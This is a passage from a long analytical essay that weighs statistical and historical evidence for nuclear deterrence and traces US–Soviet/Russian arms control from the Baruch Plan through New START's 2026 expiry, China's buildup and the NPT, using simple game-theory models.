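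Clauset called that top quarter "large" wars. Between 1823 and 1939 one began every 6.2 years on average, and between 1940 and 2003 one began every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the slowdown, he simulated histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the full list, so the odds of a large war never changed. In 62 percent of these histories there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the slower pace would have to continue for about 100 more years before it counted as a trend by the usual statistical standard. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The war in Ukraine has since passed his threshold for a large war many times over.

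Clauset concludes only that any change was not dramatic. His test is also weak. If the rate of large wars had halved permanently in 1940, a researcher with his data would still be unable to tell. The test also gives a war between two minor states the same weight as a war between superpowers. Clauset suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total unchanged. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the wait for an answer at 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included who was fighting, where and why might shorten it.

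*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin and Mao. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, there is about a 52 percent chance that a given sixty-year period has none. Sixty years without one is therefore weak evidence that deterrence, or anything else, prevented it.

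Pinker measures violence as a share of world population, which makes old wars look larger. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled up past deaths in the same way, the average gap fell to 35 years and the chance of a sixty-year gap to about 18 percent. This result is more favorable to Pinker but still not convincing. Clauset objects that the adjustment assumes war deaths rise in proportion to population, and he sees little evidence that they do.

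The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about world wars. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he put the historical average at one or two a century and said that the world would need to go another 70 to 75 years without one, or about 150 in all, to be confident that the rate had dropped. At two a century, a 150-year gap has about a 5 percent chance of arising by luck, and the 81 years since 1945 about 20 percent.

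The record still gives an undecided person some evidence that the risk of a world war fell. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the bomb had cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent or had left it at 2 percent. After 81 years without a world war, they should be about 70 percent confident that the risk fell. But the calculation would give the same result if the contentment Mueller describes, rather than the bomb, had lowered the risk.

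### Comparing pairs of states

Researchers have tried to isolate the bomb's effect by comparing pairs of states that both have it with pairs that do not. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, did this with one observation for each pair of states in each year. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts:

| | Years with war | Years without war | Wars per 100,000 pair-years |
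|---|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear-armed | 0 | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 | 13.6 |

Rauchhaus found that war was less likely between two nuclear-armed states but more likely when only one state in a pair had the bomb. His estimate implied that nuclear-armed pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2013) reported in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* that a computational error had inflated this effect by a factor of several million.

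So large a number can arise because the table records no wars between nuclear-armed pairs. A regression of this kind looks for the coefficient that makes the observed data most likely. If these pairs had fought even one war, an extremely negative coefficient would fit badly, because it would make that war almost impossible. With no wars, a more negative coefficient always fits better, though the improvement shrinks from −5 to −10 to −15, and the best fit is minus infinity. Any finite number a computer reports is just the point where it stopped searching. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to stopping at about −15.

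A sensible estimate therefore requires an extra assumption, and the answer depends on which one the researcher makes. A common correction is equivalent to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this reverses the result, because half a war in only 805 years makes nuclear-armed pairs look about four and a half times more likely to fight than other pairs. He recommends another correction that does not reverse the result, but with so few cases the estimate mostly reflects the researcher's assumption.

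Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, revisited the question with different methods and accounted for whether each pair of states had fought before. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly more or less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs.

This does not mean that they found nuclear deterrence useless. If nuclear-armed pairs had fought at the same rate as other pairs, Rauchhaus's data would contain about 0.11 wars between them, so finding none is almost no evidence either way. Adding just one war, the 1999 fighting at Kargil, which killed more than 1,000 people, would put the rate for nuclear-armed pairs at about nine times that of other pairs.

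Comparing nuclear-armed pairs of states with all other pairs is not a good test either. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that the other pairs are mostly states like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, while the nuclear-armed pairs include close allies such as Britain and France. Measuring the bomb's effect on India and Pakistan requires an estimate of how they would have behaved without it. Bailo and Goldsmith tried to estimate this by combining the records of non-nuclear pairs into an artificial pair that matched the real one before it acquired nuclear weapons. They applied the method to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, to test the stability-instability paradox. Only one of the three pairs fought clearly more at the conventional level than its artificial counterpart.

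Researchers may also be averaging over opposite effects. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war is much less likely when one nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first, because both sides know a small war could turn nuclear. If the model is right, pairs of states with secure arsenals should behave quite differently from pairs with vulnerable ones, and studies that record only whether both states have nuclear weapons will miss the difference.

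The evidence is also unsettled when only one side has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these cases, though not more war, apparently because states widen their ambitions after acquiring the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reexamined their data, allowing for differences between pairs of states. The link to low-level conflict became much weaker, but other states were still less likely to start conflicts with a nuclear-armed one.

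### When nuclear-armed states fought each other

In a monograph for the US Army's staff college, Morris counts only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers in the twentieth century: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999.

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of men died in two weeks of fighting. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had very few and could not be sure of delivering them. This superiority evidently did not deter a limited attack. That summer, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear facilities. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened the next month.

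The Soviet Union may have gone no further against China because it feared nuclear retaliation. Even one or two Chinese bombs would have been terrible, although China lacked the secure force that strategists thought deterrence required. Mueller cites the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev on another fear in Moscow, that of a long war against "a poorly armed but extremely populous and fanatical China". Either fear would have led the Soviet government to stop where it did, so its restraint does not show which one mattered.

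India and Pakistan had fought three wars, in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, before both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Early the next year, as War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* describes, Pakistani paramilitary soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights near Kargil that threatened India's main supply road in the far north. Indian troops fought up steep slopes to dislodge them. The Indian government did not let its forces cross the line, although doing so would have made it easier to cut the intruders off. After President Bill Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister, the Pakistani forces withdrew, and by late July India had restored the line.

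In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation of India's restraint at Kargil. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly agrees, arguing that an Indian government facing angry voters and an election would not have held back merely to please foreigners. But V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said the main concern was world opinion, because political leaders wanted international support for India's case. Bailo and Goldsmith, who quote both men, doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. Both explanations are consistent with India acting out of self-interest, but only Ganguly's attributes its restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

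*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists five more crises, in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. There is some reason for caution, because India and Pakistan had also avoided full-scale war for the 27 years before their nuclear tests that year. Both had signaled nuclear capabilities in the crises of 1987 and 1990, so the bomb may explain the absence of full-scale war late in that period, but hardly throughout it.

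The most recent clash was also the most dangerous since Kargil. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India fired missiles at what it called militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next four days the two air forces fought, both sides sent drones across the border, and each attacked the other's air bases. They agreed to stop on May 10 under American pressure, though India disputes how large a role Washington played.

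In 1999 India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. In 2016 it sent soldiers across for a raid, in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit major Pakistani air bases. Each time the fighting ended well short of an invasion, as one would expect if both governments feared nuclear war. But each time India went further than before, so the point at which that fear stops it is not fixed. Neither government can find out where that point is without some risk of going past it.

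### Russia, NATO and Ukraine

Russia and NATO's leading members have avoided direct war over Ukraine, although their interests have clashed more sharply there than in any other conflict since the Cold War. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. NATO governments sent weapons but no combat troops, and they refused Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone. President Joe Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. For more than two years, his administration barred Ukraine from firing American weapons into Russia.

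This is better evidence for deterrence than most of the Cold War record, because leaders gave their reasons at the time and the alternative is easy to imagine. American-led coalitions had fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 and Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, and neither opponent had nuclear weapons. But both were also far weaker than Russia, and Western governments might have avoided a large conventional war with Russia anyway, for the reasons Mueller gives.

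Deterrence also restrained Russia. Its forces attacked Western weapons inside Ukraine but did not openly bomb the Polish airfields and depots that the weapons came through. Freedman had noticed the same pattern in 2015, writing that Russia had used force against Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but had only threatened Estonia, which was a member.

The Russian arsenal was much less useful against Ukraine itself. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged bombers that Russia uses to carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Its threats did not stop Western arms deliveries but probably slowed them, since governments sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles only after months of debate.

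Nuclear-armed rivals that are afraid to fight each other directly can still fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to engage in indirect conflict, which earlier studies had overlooked. Part of the reason may be that nuclear-armed states tend to be large powers with interests in many places, and such states would back opposite sides in other countries' wars even without nuclear weapons. In Ukraine, though, Russia's arsenal helped to keep out NATO's armies, the only ones strong enough to drive the invaders back quickly. NATO governments could protect their own countries from nuclear war by leaving the fighting to Ukrainians.

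## How the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals

Deterrence gave the superpowers a reason not to attack each other but no reason to stop building weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. The first attempt at arms control, which failed, came ten months after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

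On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Its inspectors would have free access, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out inspection. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which never accepted it.

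Each government wanted the other to give something up first, because going first would leave it vulnerable. The United States had about nine bombs and far fewer troops in Europe than the Soviet Union. If it destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, the Soviet Union could continue a secret program and become the only country with bombs. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

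In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Baruch's plan would have ended that program at once, while the United States kept its bombs for a transition of unstated length and permanently retained the knowledge of how to make more. Foreign inspectors would have traveled around the Soviet Union, a closed country, on behalf of an authority in which countries friendly to the United States could outvote the Soviets.

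Historians disagree about whether Baruch expected the Soviet Union to accept his plan. A more generous plan would still have faced the problem that, if every other country had disarmed, a government that had hidden even five nuclear weapons would have had an enormous advantage.

### Forty years of growth

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the United States had about 170. The American stockpile grew to more than 18,000 by 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Many were short-range weapons such as artillery shells, land mines, depth charges and antiaircraft rockets, which were cheap to add once the factories existed. As the armed services retired these weapons, the American total fell without any treaty requiring it. The Soviet stockpile kept growing and passed the American total in the late 1970s.

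The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear risk. By then the superpowers had been signing arms control agreements for more than twenty years, beginning with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

Kristensen estimated that 22,600 warheads remained in 2010, and 12,187 remained in January 2026. The total fell by about 2,000 a year up to 2010 and has fallen by about 650 a year since.

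The number of warheads that armed forces could use, however, reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has grown every year since, to 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total does not show this rise because it also includes 2,442 retired warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, that have yet to be dismantled. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year, which would make the total rise too.

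### The race as a repeated game

If an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, both sides will arm if they choose only once. But the United States and the Soviet Union faced the choice repeatedly, so each could punish the other later for cheating.

Suppose that each year a government gets 5 if it arms while the other holds back (T, for temptation), 3 if both hold back (R), 1 if both arm (P) and 0 if it alone holds back. Suppose also that each government holds back until the other arms, then arms forever. Let d be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. This weight is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the rivalry to last, and close to 0 for one that cares only about the present.

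Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If cheating goes undetected for two years, the cheater collects 5 twice before punishment starts. The condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71. If it goes undetected for five years, d must be at least 0.87. Slow detection can therefore ruin an agreement that both governments would have kept if they could detect cheating quickly.

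The threshold also depends on how much a cheater gains. In 1946 a few hidden bombs might have been decisive. If T were 21, d would have to be at least 0.9. Once each side had thousands of warheads, a few hundred more made little difference. If T were 3.5, the threshold would drop to 0.2. This may partly explain why restraint came so late, because it was easier to agree on limits when both sides already had far more warheads than they needed.

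The numbers are invented and matter less than two features of the model. First, shared interest makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to arm, arming is its best reply however patient it is, so moving to mutual restraint takes negotiation. Second, patience helps only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to an open race. A government that expects to gain ground in a race has a P higher than its R, and no value of d will make it hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock.

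### How each side checked the other

Detection improved suddenly in August 1960, when the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. That one roll covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights. American intelligence had forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, using the new photographs, it estimated the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

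The first agreements limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes because satellite images could reveal a silo, which takes many months to dig, but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other ways of watching from a distance, or to hide their launchers from them.

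Counting warheads required on-site inspectors, who were not allowed in until the 1990s. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the two sides exchanged data on the locations of their missiles and bombers and made eighteen inspections a year, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews with former negotiators. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the covered objects inside. The negotiators had agreed on details down to the flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape that inspectors could bring.

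Checking one missile at a time can be an effective way to detect cheating. If a government put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty would have an 88 percent chance. The government would also risk exposure through mismatched data or satellite observation while it moved the warheads.

Inspection can slow an arms race even when nobody cheats. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that as intelligence agencies lose confidence, their estimates cover a wider range of possibilities, and commanders then "ask for more stuff". Inspections narrow that range, so planning for the worst plausible case, as McNamara habitually did, calls for fewer extra weapons.

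### Why arms control is rare

Arms control is much rarer than one would expect if mutual restraint saves both sides money and inspectors can catch cheats. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to be sure that the other is complying. But the same openness can let a rival learn where a state's weapons are, how many of them work and how they might be destroyed. If assurance requires more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

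The cases are Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

The argument fits the early Cold War well. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. The Soviet leadership dismissed this as spying. It had good reason to refuse even if it had no plan to cheat, since its long-range forces were much weaker than Americans believed, and photographs would have revealed that weakness and the locations of its bases. Satellites later took the photographs without permission. Once they had exposed this information, letting the other side use the images to verify a treaty added very little risk.

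Submarines and hardened silos helped too, because it is safer to tell an enemy how many missiles you have if it cannot destroy them. The theory is hard to test on the Cold War alone, because satellites, secure second-strike forces and warmer relations between the governments all arrived within about a decade of each other, and any of them could explain why agreements began when they did. The inspections of the 1990s are also ambiguous evidence, because openness may have become less dangerous by then, or the Soviet government may have become too weak to keep refusing it.

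### What the agreements limited

The main agreements dealt mostly with "strategic" weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each superpower could strike the other's homeland.

| Agreement | Main limits | Left unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, for five years, at about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | Warheads per missile, accuracy, bombers |
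| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defense sites each, with 100 interceptors per site; one site each from 1974 | Offensive weapons |
| Unilateral initiatives, 1991 | Most short-range weapons, by parallel promises | Short-range bombs for aircraft; no inspections |
| START I, signed 1991 | 6,000 warheads, by agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Stored warheads, short-range weapons |
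| New START, signed 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers in all | Stored warheads, short-range weapons |

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the Soviet Union was adding some 200 launchers a year. The United States had added none since 1967, and Congress was unwilling to fund more. A freeze allowed President Richard Nixon to end the Soviet buildup by giving up only launchers he was not going to build. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev got American recognition as an equal, more launchers than the United States, and permission to keep his heaviest missiles.

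Both sides then kept the agreement and continued to arm. The United States had started fitting missiles with several warheads each in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s, and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

The ABM Treaty restrained more. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had told President Johnson in 1967 that it made no sense to object to defensive weapons. His government changed its mind once the United States began work on a missile defense, probably because American technology was better and a nationwide defense would have weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate. Nixon was trading away a program that had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice president broke a tie. The Soviet Union kept its one site, around Moscow. The United States opened its own in North Dakota in 1975 and closed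 it within months, so it seems unlikely that the treaty alone kept it from building a national defense. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after its government came to want missile defenses more than the treaty.

The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon's officials supported SALT for conflicting reasons. Some hoped to calm the arms race. Others, especially in the Pentagon, wanted to stop the Soviet Union from adding launchers, where it was ahead, so that the United States could spend its money on accuracy and multiple warheads, where it led. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the military chiefs tied their support for the agreements to funding for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. Green found the same attitude in the records of later administrations.

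Maurer's evidence explains how a treaty could satisfy both hawks and doves and why spending on new weapons rose afterward, but it reveals less about Soviet motives. The American plan worked only for a while, because SALT I permitted large Soviet missiles that could carry more warheads than American ones once Soviet engineers learned to fit several on each missile.

Self-interest can therefore explain why both sides signed, but their agreement was closer to a set of rules for the arms race than to mutual restraint. A follow-up agreement, SALT II, set equal limits on launchers in 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and the US Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides largely kept to it until 1986.

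The fastest cuts came without a treaty or mutual inspections. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke apart. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and take its short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked Gorbachev to do something similar, and eight days later Gorbachev did. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992.

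The American and Soviet promises to cut short-range nuclear weapons are the best Cold War example of self-interest producing restraint by itself. The United States no longer had a use for these weapons because the Red Army was leaving Central Europe, and the Soviet government was in danger of losing track of its own, so each side gained by getting rid of them. But the promises were also easy to leave half-finished, and Russia still has many more short-range weapons than the United States.

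START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was the first agreement to require deep cuts in long-range weapons. American negotiators mainly wanted to reduce the Soviet Union's 308 heavy missiles, which carried ten warheads each and could destroy American missile silos. The treaty halved their number. Gorbachev wanted a cheaper arsenal and had hoped to limit American missile defense research in return, but he dropped that condition. Because a bomber armed only with nuclear bombs counted as one warhead no matter how many it carried, both sides could exceed the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and both sides finished their cuts in 2001. In the meantime, the United States deployed the B-2 bomber and Russia deployed a new generation of land-based missiles.

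New START replaced it in February 2011. Russia's force was shrinking with age, and in the treaty's first data exchange Russia declared only 521 deployed missiles and bombers, well under the limit of 700. The treaty kept the richer United States from pulling further ahead, and it restored the inspections the United States had lost when START I expired in 2009. To win votes in the Senate, President Barack Obama promised large sums for nuclear modernization. Both countries are now replacing nearly all their missiles, submarines and bombers, but the work is late and over budget. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and that America's Sentinel missile will cost about 81 percent more than planned.

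It is hard to say how much treaties contributed to the fall from 70,000 warheads. None of the agreements in the table required either side to destroy warheads, as opposed to the missiles and bombers that carry them. The steepest part of the decline came as the Cold War ended, when both governments felt less threatened and had less money to spend. The treaties probably made the cuts safer and harder to reverse, because each side could see the other making them.

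### The end of New START

New START began to fail well before it expired. The two sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's limits, and the United States stopped sending its own data in response.

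Russia seems to have mostly kept to the New START limits. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, but said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines, so it could have exceeded the limit by much more. Three years of near-compliance without inspectors suggests that Russia found the limits worth keeping for its own reasons. It may also mean that Russia did not want to give the United States an excuse to add warheads first.

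On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep informally to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said it would have to cover both China's growing stockpile and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that no treaty had ever counted.

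Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on February 11 that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. This is almost exactly the rule in the repeated game, except that both sides now have very poor means of detecting violations. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but not the extra warheads that either side could load onto existing missiles.

The rest of the year brought little progress, and negotiations had still not begun in December. By September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set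 no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons had said the same about nuclear war in 2022, and they have held regular discussions since 2010 without tangible results (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

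### China's buildup and the three-way problem

China had no part in any of these treaties. It kept a small arsenal for decades but has more than doubled it since 2019. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States has now. The number of Chinese launchers has grown faster. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it had loaded only some of its new silos.

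Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has depended on whom its leaders saw as their main enemy. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and came to consider it sufficient. On this reading, the present buildup applies the same strategy to the United States, which has better missile defenses and more accurate weapons than the Soviet Union had. Zhang therefore disagrees with the many officials in Washington who think China is racing toward equality.

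If China wants only a secure ability to retaliate, it might accept limits once it has one. If it wants equality or more, it is in deadlock with the United States for now. Either way, a freeze at today's numbers would lock in its inferiority, so its refusal to negotiate does not show which it wants. China's ambassador for disarmament said in February that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Coe and Vaynman's argument also applies to China, because inspections that established which of its silos held missiles would reveal to an attacker which ones to target.

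Adding a third country also makes warhead limits harder to agree on. If the United States insisted on at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on at least as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had none. Three countries that each wanted only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack would not have this problem, because the number each needed would depend more on how well its own weapons were protected than on matching a total.

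American policy could still move toward either restraint or a buildup. Some advocates want a larger force in case the country has to deter Russia and China at once. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR he would put more warheads on some existing missiles to cover the new targets in China. Vaynman replied that Russia and China would then add more too, "and you're back with the same problem". In August, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that nobody could "absolutely dominate" because both the United States and China had nuclear weapons. He came close to accepting that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. His nuclear review was reportedly going to put less weight on destroying enemy forces before they could be fired. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), that change could remove much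 of the case for a strategic buildup. The review also favors more short-range weapons for limited nuclear strikes. Meanwhile, Congress has paid for work to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and the administration is planning Golden Dome, a national missile shield of the kind that the ABM Treaty banned.

### Was a shared interest enough?

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that limits still serve the self-interest of all three powers, because an open race would cost a great deal and leave none of them safer. It recommended that Trump accept Putin's offer and add some means of verification. If the paper is right about the American interest, the United States did not act on that interest when it refused the offer. The refusal alone does not show that the government had a different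 interest.

Neither side needed more warheads to deter the other, and each could expect the other to match whatever it added, so both stood to lose little from a one-year extension. But the offer had no inspections, so the United States would have had to trust Russia's word. The offer also did not cover China or short-range weapons, the two things Washington cared about most. The Trump administration seems to have preferred no agreement for a while to one that left both out. Two sides that both want limits can still lose them because they want different limits and each thinks it can safely wait.

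It is too early to judge whether restraint will survive without the treaty, which is the more direct test of self-interest alone. As of August the American government had not said whether it would enlarge its strategic force. Loading more warheads onto submarines would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port, and adding them to land-based missiles would take longer. So even if the government had decided in February to exceed the old limits, there might be little visible sign of it yet.

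The superpowers used to be better at keeping arms control separate from their other disputes. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbor, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies, and two weeks later Brezhnev received him in Moscow to sign SALT I. In 2023 Putin suspended New START over American support for Ukraine, and in 2024 China broke off nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Russian officials now say they will not discuss nuclear limits while the United States treats them as separate from the rest of the relationship. The interest in avoiding an arms race may be as strong as it was in 1972, but Russia and China have both shown that they will put other goals ahead of it.

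## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: who gave up what, and why

The United States and the Soviet Union began working together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries well before they agreed to limit their own arsenals. In August 1967 their delegates in Geneva presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they were still arguing about it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It now has about 190 members. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

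### What each side promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its industry.

| Article | Who promises | What |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or help other states make them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to make, receive or control nuclear weapons |
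| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | To let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material |
| III | All members | To export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under inspection |
| IV | All members | To respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy and share the technology |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament |

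Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can look for violations of Article II. Article VI requires only negotiation and sets no deadline, so a nuclear-weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and still claim to be complying. Article IV leaves a different gap by allowing members to build plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. A government could build such plants under inspection, then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice with most of what it needs for a bomb.

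The nuclear-weapon states gave up little that they wanted to do. None was eager to give other countries nuclear weapons, and each could now expect fewer nuclear-armed enemies and fewer allies able to start a nuclear war on their own. The other members gave up the option of building a bomb and opened their nuclear industries to foreign inspectors. In return, they got access to reactors and fuel, a promise of disarmament talks, and their neighbors' commitment not to build a bomb either.

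Some governments' decisions depended mainly on whether their neighbors got nuclear weapons. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily but had no desire to. He said its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*).

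### Neighbors who would both rather go without

Erlander was describing an assurance game. Suppose a bomb program lowers a government's payoff by 5, counting money and damaged relations, and being the only one of two neighbors with the bomb raises it by 2. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 2 − 5 = −3 and its neighbor gets −10. If both build, neither has an advantage and each gets −5.

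Let p be the chance, in one government's estimate, that its neighbor is building in secret. Abstaining is then worth −10p and building is worth −5p − 3(1 − p), so abstaining is better when

p < 3/8, or 37.5 percent

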